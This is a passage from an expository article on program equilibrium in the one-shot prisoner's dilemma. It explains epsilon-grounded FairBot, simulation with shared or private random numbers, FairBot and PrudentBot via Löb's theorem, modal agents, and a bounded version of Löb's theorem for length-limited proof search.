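When two copies meet, each call has a probability ε of cooperating outright and ending the chain. The chain is still running after n calls with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero, so the programs halt with probability 1. The last call returns "cooperate" and every earlier call copies that answer, so two copies always cooperate, however small ε is. If the program instead defected outright with probability ε, two copies would always defect.

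### How large epsilon can be

DefectBot can exploit the outright cooperation. It meets cooperation with probability ε and earns 3ε on average, while the epsilon-grounded FairBot averages −ε.

To check for an equilibrium, let Row submit any program at all against Column's epsilon-grounded FairBot. Suppose Row's program cooperates with probability p when it faces this opponent. Column's program cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise runs Row's program, which again cooperates with probability p. So Column's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, and Row averages

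3(ε + (1 − ε)p) − p = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p.

If ε is below 2/3, Row's expected payoff rises with p and reaches its maximum of 2 at p = 1, so Row does best by cooperating for certain, as another epsilon-grounded FairBot does. If ε is above 2/3, Row does best by always defecting. Cooperation is therefore stable exactly when ε is at most 2/3.

Row would gain by cooperating in the simulation and defecting in the real game, but it can't do both, because the simulation runs the same code on the same input. A program can randomise, but it defects with the same probability in both.

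The two players can choose different values of ε. Oesterheld states the result for any two values between 0 and 2/3, as long as at least one is positive. One player can submit the plain copying program (ε = 0), because the other's program will eventually end the chain.

With a smaller ε, the program is less exploitable but takes longer to run. The number of nested simulations averages (1 − ε)/ε, or about 1/ε when ε is small.

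| ε | DefectBot earns | Epsilon-grounded FairBot earns against DefectBot | Average depth of simulation between two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 2 | −2/3 | 0.5 |

Filan called the long chains wasteful, since the programs call each other many times only to copy the same answer. Oesterheld agreed, but suggested that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern, draw the depth of the chain at random and skip the calls.

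Simulation also has a practical advantage over proof. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* notes that we can run a large neural network even if we can't prove anything useful about it.

### Should a program exploit CooperateBot?

The epsilon-grounded FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, when it could have got 3 by defecting. Filan considered this a flaw, because some people do submit naive programs. Oesterheld was less sure, because an opponent who understands the game may have a reason for submitting CooperateBot.

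Such an opponent could draw a program at random from a ladder with CooperateBot on the bottom rung. Each higher rung holds a program that cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with the program one rung down. Suppose that each rung is 1 − ε times as likely as the one below it. With the payoffs used here, a player who defects against one rung gains 1 there but loses 3 on the rung above, where the program defects in return. The expected loss is at least as large as the expected gain if 3(1 − ε) ≥ 1, so once again defection brings no expected net gain when ε is at most 2/3, even against CooperateBot.

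Whether to exploit CooperateBot thus depends on who is likely to have submitted it. Oesterheld guessed that perhaps 30 percent of the programs in a typical tournament do not work, and thought it would make sense to exploit them in such a tournament. They are hard to identify, because a program would have to determine whether its opponent would still cooperate if the program itself defected, and a program that in fact cooperates has no straightforward way to simulate a version of itself that defects.

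### Simulated rounds

The epsilon-grounded FairBot is a version of tit-for-tat. Its outright cooperation corresponds to tit-for-tat's first move, and each simulation corresponds to looking at the opponent's previous move. A chain of simulations is like a repeated game that continues after each round with probability 1 − ε.

The threshold and the payoff also match. In repeated play, tit-for-tat is in equilibrium with itself when the probability d of another round is at least 1/3. Setting d = 1 − ε gives ε ≤ 2/3. A constant defector who meets tit-for-tat gets 3 in the first round and 0 afterwards. The game lasts 1/ε rounds on average, so dividing the defector's total by the average length gives 3ε, which is what DefectBot earns in the program game. In the program game, however, only one action counts, and the earlier "rounds" exist only inside the programs' simulations.

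Oesterheld used the same method to turn other strategies for repeated games into programs for a single encounter, and proved that the programs inherit properties of the original strategies, such as how far an opponent can exploit them. But the method works only for strategies that depend only on the opponent's last move. This excludes grim trigger, which depends on the whole history, and Pavlov, which depends on both players' last moves.

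Running two simulations each time would bring back the risk that the programs never halt, although it would seem to solve this problem. Suppose three players' programs each run both of the others with probability 1 − ε. The first program starts 2(1 − ε) simulations on average, and those start 4(1 − ε)² more. If ε is below 1/2, the average number keeps growing at each level, and *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that the probability of ever halting is at most ε/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.1, the programs halt with probability at most 1/9.

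### Simulating with shared random numbers

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, solves this problem by making all the simulations stop together. Each program receives a long list of random numbers between 0 and 1 as part of its input, and finds the first number below ε. The program uses that number's position to work out which round it is in.

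Suppose ε = 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. The third number is the first below 0.1, so the program is in round three. To find out what happened in round two, it runs every program, including itself, on the list with the first number removed. For round one, it removes the first two numbers. A program whose list begins with 0.04 acts without running any programs. Every simulated program is in an earlier round than the program that runs it, so the process must end.

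A program built this way can respond to the whole simulated history, so it can play grim trigger or Pavlov. The number of simulations still multiplies at each level, and when ε is below 1/2 the expected running time is infinite even though the programs halt with probability 1. But most of the simulations are duplicates. If the programs store and reuse each result, the expected time becomes finite and grows only as a power of 1/ε, provided the strategies are quick to compute.

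When all the programs receive the same list, Cooper and colleagues prove a full folk theorem. Simulation can sustain every feasible outcome that gives each player strictly more than the amount the others could hold that player to. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means every feasible pair of positive payoffs.

This construction still requires some of the coordination that simulation was supposed to make unnecessary. The players have to use the same source of random numbers, and the exact match with a repeated game requires the same ε. If their values of ε differ slightly, the programs still halt, but their behavior is harder to predict. The construction also punishes programs that use private random numbers, so the players have to agree on that rule too.

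### Simulating with private random numbers

Without a shared list of random numbers, each program feeds its own to its simulations. It therefore observes a sample of the opponent's behaviour drawn separately from the action the opponent actually takes. Two programs that simulate a third player can also get different results. Oesterheld called the simulated history in this case "complete fiction".

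An opponent that randomizes can exploit a program that simulates it only once, as a two-player trust game shows. Player 1 has 3 dollars and can keep them or send them to Player 2. Sending doubles the money to 6 dollars, and Player 2 then either returns 4 and keeps 2, or keeps everything. Suppose Player 1's program runs Player 2's program once and sends the money if the simulation returns 4 dollars. Player 2 can submit a program that keeps everything with probability 1/4, independently in the simulation and in the real game. Player 2 then receives the money with probability 3/4 and, when it does, keeps 3 dollars on average, for an expected 2.25 dollars. A program that always returned 4 dollars would earn only 2.

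If Player 1's program runs two independent simulations and sends the money only when both are fair, Player 2 earns (3/4)² × 3, or about 1.69 dollars, from the same trick, so it is no longer profitable. Player 2 can then submit a program that is always fair, and the two programs are in equilibrium. Cooper and colleagues prove that their own programs cannot sustain this outcome with private random numbers, because they follow a single simulated history and cannot take several independent samples.

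With three players, programs that only simulate cannot reach some outcomes. Cooper and colleagues describe three pirates who share 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14, and the others get nothing. Two pirates can stop a defector by both hiring lawyers, which leaves everyone with 9, but one lawyer is not enough.

Suppose the first pirate defects with probability 3/4. Each of the others independently detects this with probability at most 3/4, so both hire lawyers at most 9/16 of the time. The defector averages 10.75, which is more than 10. If the others respond by defecting instead, the first pirate still averages about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues generalize this into a proof that, without shared randomness, programs that learn about each other only by simulation cannot sustain full cooperation among the pirates. The proof assumes a mild condition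 that rules out strategic failure to halt. Tennenholtz's programs can sustain full cooperation because they compare texts and detect any substitution with certainty.

This limit does not apply to the prisoner's dilemma used here, because its payoffs are *additively separable*, which means that each player's payoff is the sum of one part that depends on their own action and one part that depends on the other's. Row gains 3 if Column cooperates and loses 1 if Row cooperates. Row's expected payoff therefore depends only on how often each player cooperates, so Column's punishment need not fall on the same occasions as Row's defection. For games of this kind, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem that needs no shared randomness. In this dilemma, simulation alone can therefore sustain any feasible pair of positive payoffs, including very unequal ones. For other games, it is still unknown exactly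 which outcomes simulation can sustain without shared randomness.

### When a simulating program meets a proof-searching one

One designer might submit an epsilon-grounded FairBot while the other submits a program that searches for proofs. Oesterheld proved that these two programs can cooperate, and that they are in equilibrium when they do.

In the easiest case, the epsilon-grounded FairBot plays against a program, due to Critch and colleagues, that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". The epsilon-grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies its opponent, so it cooperates whenever its opponent does. The proof is therefore immediate, and both programs cooperate.

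FairBot demands more, because it cooperates only if it can prove outright that its opponent cooperates. Let F be the statement that FairBot cooperates with the epsilon-grounded FairBot, and let E be the statement that the epsilon-grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot, whatever random numbers it draws. PA can prove two things from the programs' definitions:

- □E → F, because FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent does.
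- F → E, because the epsilon-grounded FairBot cooperates outright or copies FairBot.

Together these give □E → E. Löb's theorem states that if PA proves "if x is provable then x", it proves x. So PA proves E, FairBot finds the proof, and both FairBot and the epsilon-grounded FairBot cooperate. There is no regress, because FairBot reads its opponent's code without running it. PA does not normally deal with chance, so Oesterheld treats the random numbers as an input. The proof then only has to cover the inputs that trigger outright cooperation and the inputs that do not.

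CliqueBot defects against every program here except its own copies. The others defect in response, though the epsilon-grounded FairBot occasionally cooperates outright.

With a small change, PrudentBot can cooperate with the epsilon-grounded FairBot. PrudentBot normally cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot. The epsilon-grounded FairBot fails this test because it sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld relaxed the test to require only that the opponent defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1 and θ = 0.9, each player gets 2. With θ = 0.95, PrudentBot defects and gets 0.3, while the epsilon-grounded FairBot gets −0.1. The designers can use different program texts and even different methods, but they need compatible views on how much unconditional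 cooperation is acceptable.

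## Cooperation from provability logic

When FairBot plays the epsilon-grounded FairBot, only FairBot needs a proof before it cooperates. When two FairBots play each other, both need one, and it is not obvious that either will find it. Here is the program:

```
FairBot(opponent):
    if PA proves that opponent(FairBot) = Cooperate:
        return Cooperate
    return Defect
```

No computer can search through infinitely many proofs and then report that none of them proves a given statement. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) therefore gives its agents an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether PA proves the statement. A real program has to stop at some maximum proof length, but the results still hold if that maximum is large enough.

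### Why two FairBots seem to be stuck

Let F be the statement that FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself. By the definition of the program, F is true exactly when PA proves it:

F ↔ □F.

The equivalence holds if F is true and provable, in which case each FairBot has its proof and cooperates. It also seems to hold if F is false and unprovable, in which case neither has a proof and both defect. *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* describes this mutual defection as a "circle of suspicion", in which I defect because you might defect, and you might defect because I might. The rule "do whatever the other does" likewise allows either mutual cooperation or mutual defection.

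Logicians call a sentence equivalent to its own provability a Henkin sentence, after Leon Henkin, who asked whether such sentences are provable. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that they are.

Vladimir Slepnev connected Löb's result with the prisoner's dilemma in *AI cooperation in practice* (2010), a post on the online forum LessWrong. Slepnev began with a puzzle about what a single program returns. The program checks every possible proof up to some enormous length, returns 1 if it finds a proof that it returns 1, and otherwise returns 0. The answer is 1, because one of the strings of symbols it checks is a proof that it returns 1. One commenter expected an infinite regress, because the program would have to work out what it returns in order to work out what it returns. There is no regress, because the program only checks strings and never runs itself.

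Slepnev's harder puzzle involves two programs that may use different proof systems and proof-length limits. Each cooperates if it finds a proof that both return the same value. *Is there only one FairBot?* identifies this rule as equivalent to FairBot's. Slepnev offered a tentative proof that the two programs cooperate, and Barasz and colleagues credit him with the first proof that FairBot cooperates with itself.

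### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem states that if PA proves □x → x, then PA proves x.

According to the theorem, PA can prove □x → x only if it can prove x, even though □x → x merely expresses soundness for x. For example, if PA could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", it would also prove 0 = 1. That conditional is equivalent to the claim that PA is consistent, so Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows as a special case.

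The proof of Löb's theorem relies on three facts about provability in PA:

1. If PA proves x, then PA proves □x.
2. PA proves □(x → y) → (□x → □y). If an implication and its premise are both provable, so is its conclusion.
3. PA proves □x → □□x. This is the first fact again, but now as something that PA itself can prove.

It also relies on the diagonalisation lemma, which supplies a sentence L such that PA proves

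L ↔ (□L → x).

Now suppose that PA proves □x → x. The argument runs as follows:

- PA proves L → (□L → x). By facts 1 and 2, it also proves □L → (□□L → □x).
- By fact 3, □L implies □□L, so PA proves □L → □x.
- By assumption □x implies x, so PA proves □L → x.
- This is the right-hand side of the equivalence for L, so PA proves L.
- By fact 1, PA proves □L. Since it has already proved □L → x, it proves x.

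When a FairBot plays its own copy, F ↔ □F implies □F → F. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves F, so each FairBot has a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

This argument is complete, but many readers find it unsatisfying. *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* objects that a reader can follow every step without seeing a mechanism, or without being able to imagine being a player who reasons this way and decides to cooperate. Patrick LaVictoire wrote an introduction to the theorem for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley organisation that hosted much of this work. His introduction, as quoted in MIRI's *New report* (2015), says the theorem matters because it illustrates the basic kind of self-reference that arises "when an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe".

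### Two FairBots written differently

The derivation above used the fact that the two programs are identical. Barasz and colleagues call this a tidy accident and give a second proof that does without it. Let A be the statement that Row's FairBot cooperates with Column's, and let B be the statement that Column's cooperates with Row's. The two programs may be in different programming languages. All that matters is that PA can prove what each of them does:

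- □B → A, because Row's program cooperates if it can prove that Column's does.
- □A → B, because Column's program cooperates if it can prove that Row's does.

Suppose that "A and B" is provable. Then A is provable and B is provable, and the two implications give B and A. So PA proves

□(A and B) → (A and B).

By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B", and both programs cooperate.

The same argument does not prove that FairBot and its copy both defect. It would require PA to prove that if "FairBot defects" is provable, then FairBot defects. But FairBot defects only if there is *no* proof that its opponent cooperates. A proof of defection rules out a proof of cooperation only if PA is consistent, and PA cannot prove its own consistency, so the argument fails at its first step. The two outcomes are not symmetric because FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and defects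 by default.

The two FairBots do not have to use the same formal system, but they need a common core, S. Löb's theorem must hold for S, both programs' systems must prove everything that S proves, and S must be able to prove that they do. If two designers each start from PA and add their own axioms, PA can serve as the core.

The added axioms can even contradict each other. PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. Barasz and colleagues point out that a FairBot using PA+1 cooperates with a FairBot using PA plus the axiom that PA is *inconsistent*. If PA is consistent, the second system is also consistent, but it is not sound, and a FairBot that relies on it can be exploited. Its false axiom lets it prove that a program with the rule "cooperate only if PA proves 0 = 1" cooperates, when the program actually defects. A common core of axioms is enough for two FairBots to cooperate,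 but each FairBot's safety depends on the soundness of its whole system.

In a later draft, *Loebian cooperation version 2* (2012), Slepnev described a family of programs, any two of which cooperate with each other and are in equilibrium. A program belongs to the family if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, and if there is a short enough proof that it cooperates whenever it can prove that it and its opponent act alike. Neither condition concerns how the program is written, and Slepnev noted that the family includes different implementations of one algorithm as well as programs that use stronger theories.

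### Modal agents and how to compute their matches

FairBot is an example of what Barasz and colleagues call a *modal agent*. A modal agent's action depends only on what is provable about how its opponent acts towards it and towards a fixed list of simpler modal agents. The agent can therefore be described completely by a formula in which every statement about the opponent is inside a box. FairBot's formula is □(my opponent cooperates with me), CooperateBot's is "true", and DefectBot's is "false". The agents on the list have to be simpler so that no two agents can be defined in terms of each other.

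We can work out a match between modal agents without searching for proofs, by using a series of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Every statement is true or false in each world. The only rule is that □x is true in a world exactly when x is true in every lower-numbered world.

World 0 has no worlds below it, so every boxed statement is true there, including □⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1. World 0 therefore represents the false supposition that PA is inconsistent and proves everything. In world 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 is not. In world 2, PA+1 is also consistent, but PA+2, which adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, is not. In each higher world, one more of these systems is consistent. Since all of them are consistent in reality, an agent's real action is the one it settles on as the world numbers rise.

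When FairBot plays against itself, □F is true automatically in world 0, so F is true and FairBot cooperates. In world 1, F is true in the only world below, so FairBot cooperates again. The same holds in every later world, so FairBot cooperates with itself.

Against DefectBot, FairBot cooperates in world 0, since every boxed statement is true there. It defects in world 1 because DefectBot defects in world 0. It defects in every later world for the same reason, so its real action is to defect.

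A comment on *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* notes that FairBot follows grim trigger, a strategy from repeated play, across these worlds. In each world it cooperates if and only if its opponent has cooperated in all earlier ones. Unlike the epsilon-grounded FairBot's outright cooperation, FairBot's "cooperation" with DefectBot in world 0 does not lower its payoff, because only the action it settles on counts.

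*Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* explains why every modal agent's action eventually stops changing from one world to the next. A boxed statement is true in world 0. If it becomes false in a later world, the statement inside the box was false in some lower world. That lower world is also below all later worlds, so the boxed statement stays false. Each boxed statement therefore changes at most once. An agent's action is a combination of finitely many boxed statements, so it can change only finitely many times.

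The method also shows why these matches have only one possible outcome. An agent's action in a world depends only on what happened in lower worlds, so there is only one way to fill in the actions from world 0 upward. If both players instead follow the rule "do whatever the other does", which has no boxes, each player's action depends on the other's action in the same world, so they could both cooperate or both defect. *A primer on provability logic* states the general result that boxed equations of this kind always have exactly one solution. The primer adds that deciding what is provable in this logic is very hard in the worst case. But the formulas for these agents are short, and a program by Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff computed the matches quickly enough to verify the paper's examples.

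### PrudentBot

Like the epsilon-grounded FairBot, FairBot gives up a point by cooperating with CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues wanted an agent that would take the extra point and still cooperate with FairBot and with itself. An earlier candidate called Masquerade could not cooperate with the original FairBot, and Barasz and colleagues found nothing better until they had the program for computing matches. With its help they arrived at PrudentBot:

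```
PrudentBot(opponent):
    if PA proves that opponent(PrudentBot) = Cooperate
    and PA+1 proves that opponent(DefectBot) = Defect:
        return Cooperate
    return Defect
```

The check in PA makes PrudentBot unexploitable, just as it does for FairBot. The check on DefectBot excludes opponents that cooperate with everyone.

To see why that check needs PA+1, suppose PrudentBot plays a copy of itself. It has to prove that the copy defects against DefectBot. The copy would cooperate with DefectBot only if PA proved that DefectBot cooperates, and because DefectBot always defects, PA would prove this only if it were inconsistent. PA cannot prove its own consistency, but PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so PA+1 can prove that the copy defects. If PrudentBot used PA for both checks, it could not prove this, and two copies would defect against each other.

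The match between PrudentBot and CooperateBot shows how an agent can change its action before it settles. CooperateBot provably cooperates with PrudentBot, so everything depends on the DefectBot check. PA+1 proves a statement exactly when PA proves "if PA is consistent, then this statement", so the check has the form

□(if PA is consistent, CooperateBot defects against DefectBot).

CooperateBot never defects, so the statement in brackets is true only where PA is inconsistent, which is world 0. The boxed statement is true in world 0 because no worlds lie below it, and in world 1 because the bracketed statement is true in world 0, the only world below. It is false from world 2 upward because the bracketed statement is false in world 1. PrudentBot therefore cooperates in worlds 0 and 1 and defects in all higher worlds, so in reality it defects.

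| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| FairBot against DefectBot | cooperates | defects | defects | defects |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | cooperates | cooperates | defects | defects |

Against FairBot and against itself, PrudentBot passes its opponent's test and its opponent passes the DefectBot check. What remains is the circle □A → B and □B → A, so Löb's theorem again leads to cooperation. Here are all the matches among the four agents, with Row's payoff first:

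| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **FairBot** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

FairBot and PrudentBot are unexploitable, so any pairing of the two is an equilibrium. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* adds that a FairBot and a PrudentBot form a *strong* equilibrium, meaning the players cannot both gain even by switching strategies together. The ordinary dilemma has no strong equilibrium, because two defectors could both gain by agreeing to cooperate.

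PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against each of the four opponents in the table, but not against every opponent. Against a program that cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot, FairBot meets the condition and gets 2, while PrudentBot fails it and gets 0. Arbital's *Modal combat*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, is therefore incorrect in general when it says that PrudentBot dominates FairBot.

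Cooperation is harder to achieve between two PrudentBots with different formal systems than between two FairBots. In an online discussion of their paper, Barasz and colleagues said that two such PrudentBots cooperate exactly when the system each uses for its DefectBot check can prove the consistency of the system the other uses to prove cooperation. A PrudentBot that uses PA and PA+1 therefore defects against one that uses PA+1 and PA+2, because PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency. A designer can avoid most such failures by choosing a much stronger system for the DefectBot check. A PrudentBot that uses PA and PA+100 cooperates with the standard version, and also with one that uses PA+99 and PA+1000. The stronger check makes it no less safe, because its safety depends only on the proof that its opponent cooperates with it.

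### Why PrudentBot has to ask about a third program

PrudentBot's choice depends on how its opponent treats DefectBot, which seems odd because DefectBot is not in the game. A commenter on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* found the choice of DefectBot "a little hacked", since what matters is whether the opponent would defect if PrudentBot itself defected.

Barasz and colleagues proved that a modal agent cannot both achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot if it considers only its own match-up with each opponent. It must also consider how the opponent acts against some third program.

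To prove this, suppose that such an agent X achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that X cooperates with it, so PA must have such a proof. PA can then also prove that FairBot finds this proof and cooperates with X. CooperateBot provably cooperates with X too. X's action depends only on what is provable about how its opponent treats X, which is the same for both opponents, so X must also cooperate with CooperateBot.

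FairBot and CooperateBot differ in how they would respond to other agents. Only FairBot's cooperation depends on its opponent, but this difference is not visible in a match where both of them cooperate.

*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* proposes an agent that replaces DefectBot with the supposition that the agent's own program provably defects, but its author later found a flaw that seemed fatal. Showing that a FairBot-like opponent would defect under that supposition requires assuming that the proof system is consistent. This assumption has to hold inside the imagined world where the opponent responds, and assuming it about the real world does not ensure that. PA+1 solves this difficulty for the original PrudentBot.

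### Why there is no best modal agent

PrudentBot does better than FairBot against CooperateBot, but no program can earn the most possible against every opponent. For any program X, someone could write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X.

That opponent is contrived, and it has to recognise X by its code, which modal agents cannot do. But modal agents can also punish arbitrary features of an opponent's behaviour. Barasz and colleagues give the example of TrollBot, which cooperates with an opponent only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 2 against TrollBot, while PrudentBot gets 0. A program can get TrollBot to cooperate only by cooperating with DefectBot, which gives the program −1. TrollBot itself defects against DefectBot, so two TrollBots defect against each other. More generally, whenever two modal agents behave differently towards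 some modal agent, another modal agent cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. Any agent can therefore meet an opponent that penalises it for playing well against others.

JustBot shows a different problem. It cooperates with an opponent if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with *FairBot*. FairBot uses exactly the same test, so the two programs take the same action against every opponent. But FairBot's test concerns FairBot itself, while JustBot's concerns another program. An opponent that cooperates with FairBot's exact code and defects against everything else gets JustBot to cooperate and earns 3. The right way to treat JustBot is to exploit it, and the right way to treat FairBot is to cooperate. No modal agent can do both, because a modal agent has to treat two opponents alike if PA proves that they always act alike. (CliqueBot can treat such opponents differently,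 so it is not a modal agent.)

The remaining obstacle is that a modal agent can look only a limited number of levels ahead. WaitFairBot, which comes in versions numbered by K, defects in every world up to and including world K. After that, it cooperates as long as its opponent has cooperated with it in every world from K onward. So to get WaitFairBot to cooperate, the opponent must already be cooperating in world K, when WaitFairBot has only defected.

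Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot settles on defection by some world n. If K is larger than n, WaitFairBot acts just like DefectBot before world K, so the agent is defecting in world K. WaitFairBot then defects forever, and both players get 0 when they could have had 2. A designer who knows K can write a modal agent that waits long enough, but that agent will fail against a version of WaitFairBot with a larger K.

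The same race to look further ahead is more damaging in other games. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* proves that for any finite set of modal agents on one side, some modal agent on the other side beats them all. This agent responds in each world to what its opponent did in the world before, so it wins once the opponent's move stops changing from world to world. The game therefore has no equilibrium, even if the players choose their modal agents at random. It does have equilibria if the agents can randomise their moves.

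Barasz and colleagues thought PrudentBot was "good enough" in the prisoner's dilemma against the modal agents one might expect to encounter. Some ignore predictions, as CooperateBot and DefectBot do, and others respond to them sensibly, as FairBot does. TrollBot and JustBot are unlikely to arise naturally. Barasz and colleagues had no formal way to state this, and they left open whether a useful definition of the best modal agent exists.

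A more modest aim is to find a modal agent that meets a fixed list of demands. Every agent on one finite list must cooperate with it, and it must defect against every agent on another. *Modal SAT self cooperation* shows that if any modal agent can meet all these demands, then some modal agent can meet them and also cooperate with itself.

Interest in modal agents later declined. A commenter on the Arbital entry concludes that the evidence suggests they are not optimal in any deeply useful sense. The commenter describes them as a way to illustrate a few basic concepts and instead recommends logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements. The theorems about FairBot and PrudentBot still hold, but they have not led to a general account of how a rational agent should play.

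### Is it right to exploit CooperateBot?

The case for PrudentBot over FairBot depends on whether one should defect against CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. Some people think it is a virtue that FairBot cooperates with it. Barasz and colleagues reply that these people are imagining CooperateBot as a person. In their deliberately silly example, you have a cold and must decide whether to go out and infect your friends. The virus could mutate to make you much sicker, which would give it a small chance of causing a large outbreak, but you know that it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus plays the role of CooperateBot, yet nobody feels obliged to repay the virus by spreading it.

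Things in the world are not labelled as agents or non-agents. Anything that does not predict your actions can count as a CooperateBot or a DefectBot in some suitably defined game, and an agent should not make concessions to a rock that happened not to fall on it. Barasz and colleagues say, however, that one might well negotiate with a virus that could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly.

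The payoffs already reflect any sympathy a player might feel for its opponent, such as pity for a CooperateBot that could suffer. A player who cares enough about the opponent to prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting it is therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma.

The better objection is strategic. A commenter on the paper's announcement described a ladder of programs, like the one Oesterheld discussed, in which each program copies what its opponent does against the program below. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot on the bottom rung, so the next program defects against PrudentBot, and so on up the ladder. PrudentBot gets 3 at the bottom and 0 on every other rung, while FairBot gets 2 everywhere. With these payoffs, PrudentBot averages more than FairBot only if more than two thirds of the ladder programs it meets are CooperateBots.

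Barasz and colleagues accepted the example but expected CooperateBots to be more common, since they regard them as occurring naturally while someone has to design the higher rungs. That is plausible if most "opponents" are rocks and viruses, but less so if every opponent is a program that someone wrote after thinking about how others would play. FairBot may also benefit from being simpler. Another commenter noted that a complicated program is harder for others to trust, and when trust requires a proof, complexity can make that proof longer or harder to find.

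### Whether rational agents will therefore cooperate

Barasz and colleagues say their results do not yet imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. The most artificial part of the set-up is the perfectly reliable exchange of source code. The next is the amount of computation, because even the versions with limited proof length might take impossibly long to run. Commenters on their announcement suggested that a program could carry a proof of its own good conduct for others to check, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

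The theorems also do not apply directly to people, whose ability to read each other only slightly resembles reading source code. Governments and corporations may be closer to the model, but Barasz and colleagues do not consider the results straightforward to apply to them either. They say the theorems show that a better approach to such decisions is possible, but not that it is practical.

LaVictoire and colleagues add that more realistic agents would rely on probabilities where FairBot relies on proofs, and might be uncertain about each other's code. They think the results may extend to such agents, to the extent that deduction remains important to how those agents reason.

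## Proofs of limited length and machine-checked outcomes

A real program can't consult the oracle that FairBot relies on, so it has to stop searching at some point. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is a FairBot that gives up after checking every possible proof of at most k characters:

```
DupocBot(k)(opponent):
    if a proof of at most k characters shows that
       opponent(DupocBot(k)) = Cooperate:
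        return Cooperate
    return Defect
```

Like FairBot, DupocBot is unexploitable, whatever its proof-length limit k. But if k is too small to allow a proof that CooperateBot cooperates, DupocBot defects against CooperateBot.

### Why two DupocBots seem certain to defect

Two DupocBots seem to face the same circularity as two FairBots, and the limit on proof length seems to make it worse. A proof that one cooperates would seem to have to describe the other's proof, which would describe another, and so on, and no finite limit k is large enough to include every layer. If so, both searches would fail and both programs would defect.

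Almost everyone reasons this way at first. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Critch reports putting the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, none of whom gave a correct answer with a valid argument. Critch and colleagues later gave about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty five minutes to discuss it in small groups, and about 95 percent predicted defection.

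DupocBot(k) checks only what its opponent does against DupocBot(k), so the match between two programs with a smaller limit is irrelevant. It therefore doesn't help to work down from k to smaller limits, as backward induction works back from the last round.

### Löb's theorem with a limit on length

The prediction is wrong for large k. The reason is a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which Critch (2019), in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion*, published in a logic journal. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let S be the proof system that the programs use. Suppose S proves, for all k at once,

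□ₖp(k) → p(k).

Then S proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. The full theorem also allows limits other than k, such as k/2, as long as they grow fast enough.

The theorem makes four assumptions about S:

- S can express every computable function, so it can describe what programs do.
- Writing down the number k takes about log k characters, as it does in binary.
- Proofs can use abbreviations, so a long expression has to appear in full only once.
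- If a statement has a proof of n characters, S can prove that such a proof exists, at a cost that does not grow too fast with n. Critch expected the cost to be proportional to n in realistic systems.

Cooperation is possible because one proof of fixed length can cover every k. Applying it to a particular k adds little more than the digits of k, so the length allowed grows much faster than the length needed. If k is 10¹⁰⁰, for example, it has 333 binary digits, while the search allows proofs of up to 10¹⁰⁰ characters.

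The proof follows the unlimited version, but it keeps track of lengths. The diagonalisation lemma supplies a statement L(k) such that S proves, for every k,

L(k) ↔ (Q(k) → p(k)),

where Q(k) says that L(k) has a proof of at most √k characters. (The square root is just a convenient choice between log k and k, and it works if the cost of checking a proof is proportional to its length.)

- Suppose Q(k) is true, so L(k) has a proof of at most √k characters. S can then also prove Q(k), at a cost proportional to √k. Together these give a proof of p(k), and for large k its total length is below k. By assumption, p(k) follows.
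- So S proves Q(k) → p(k) for all large k, which is the same as proving L(k). This is a single proof of fixed length.
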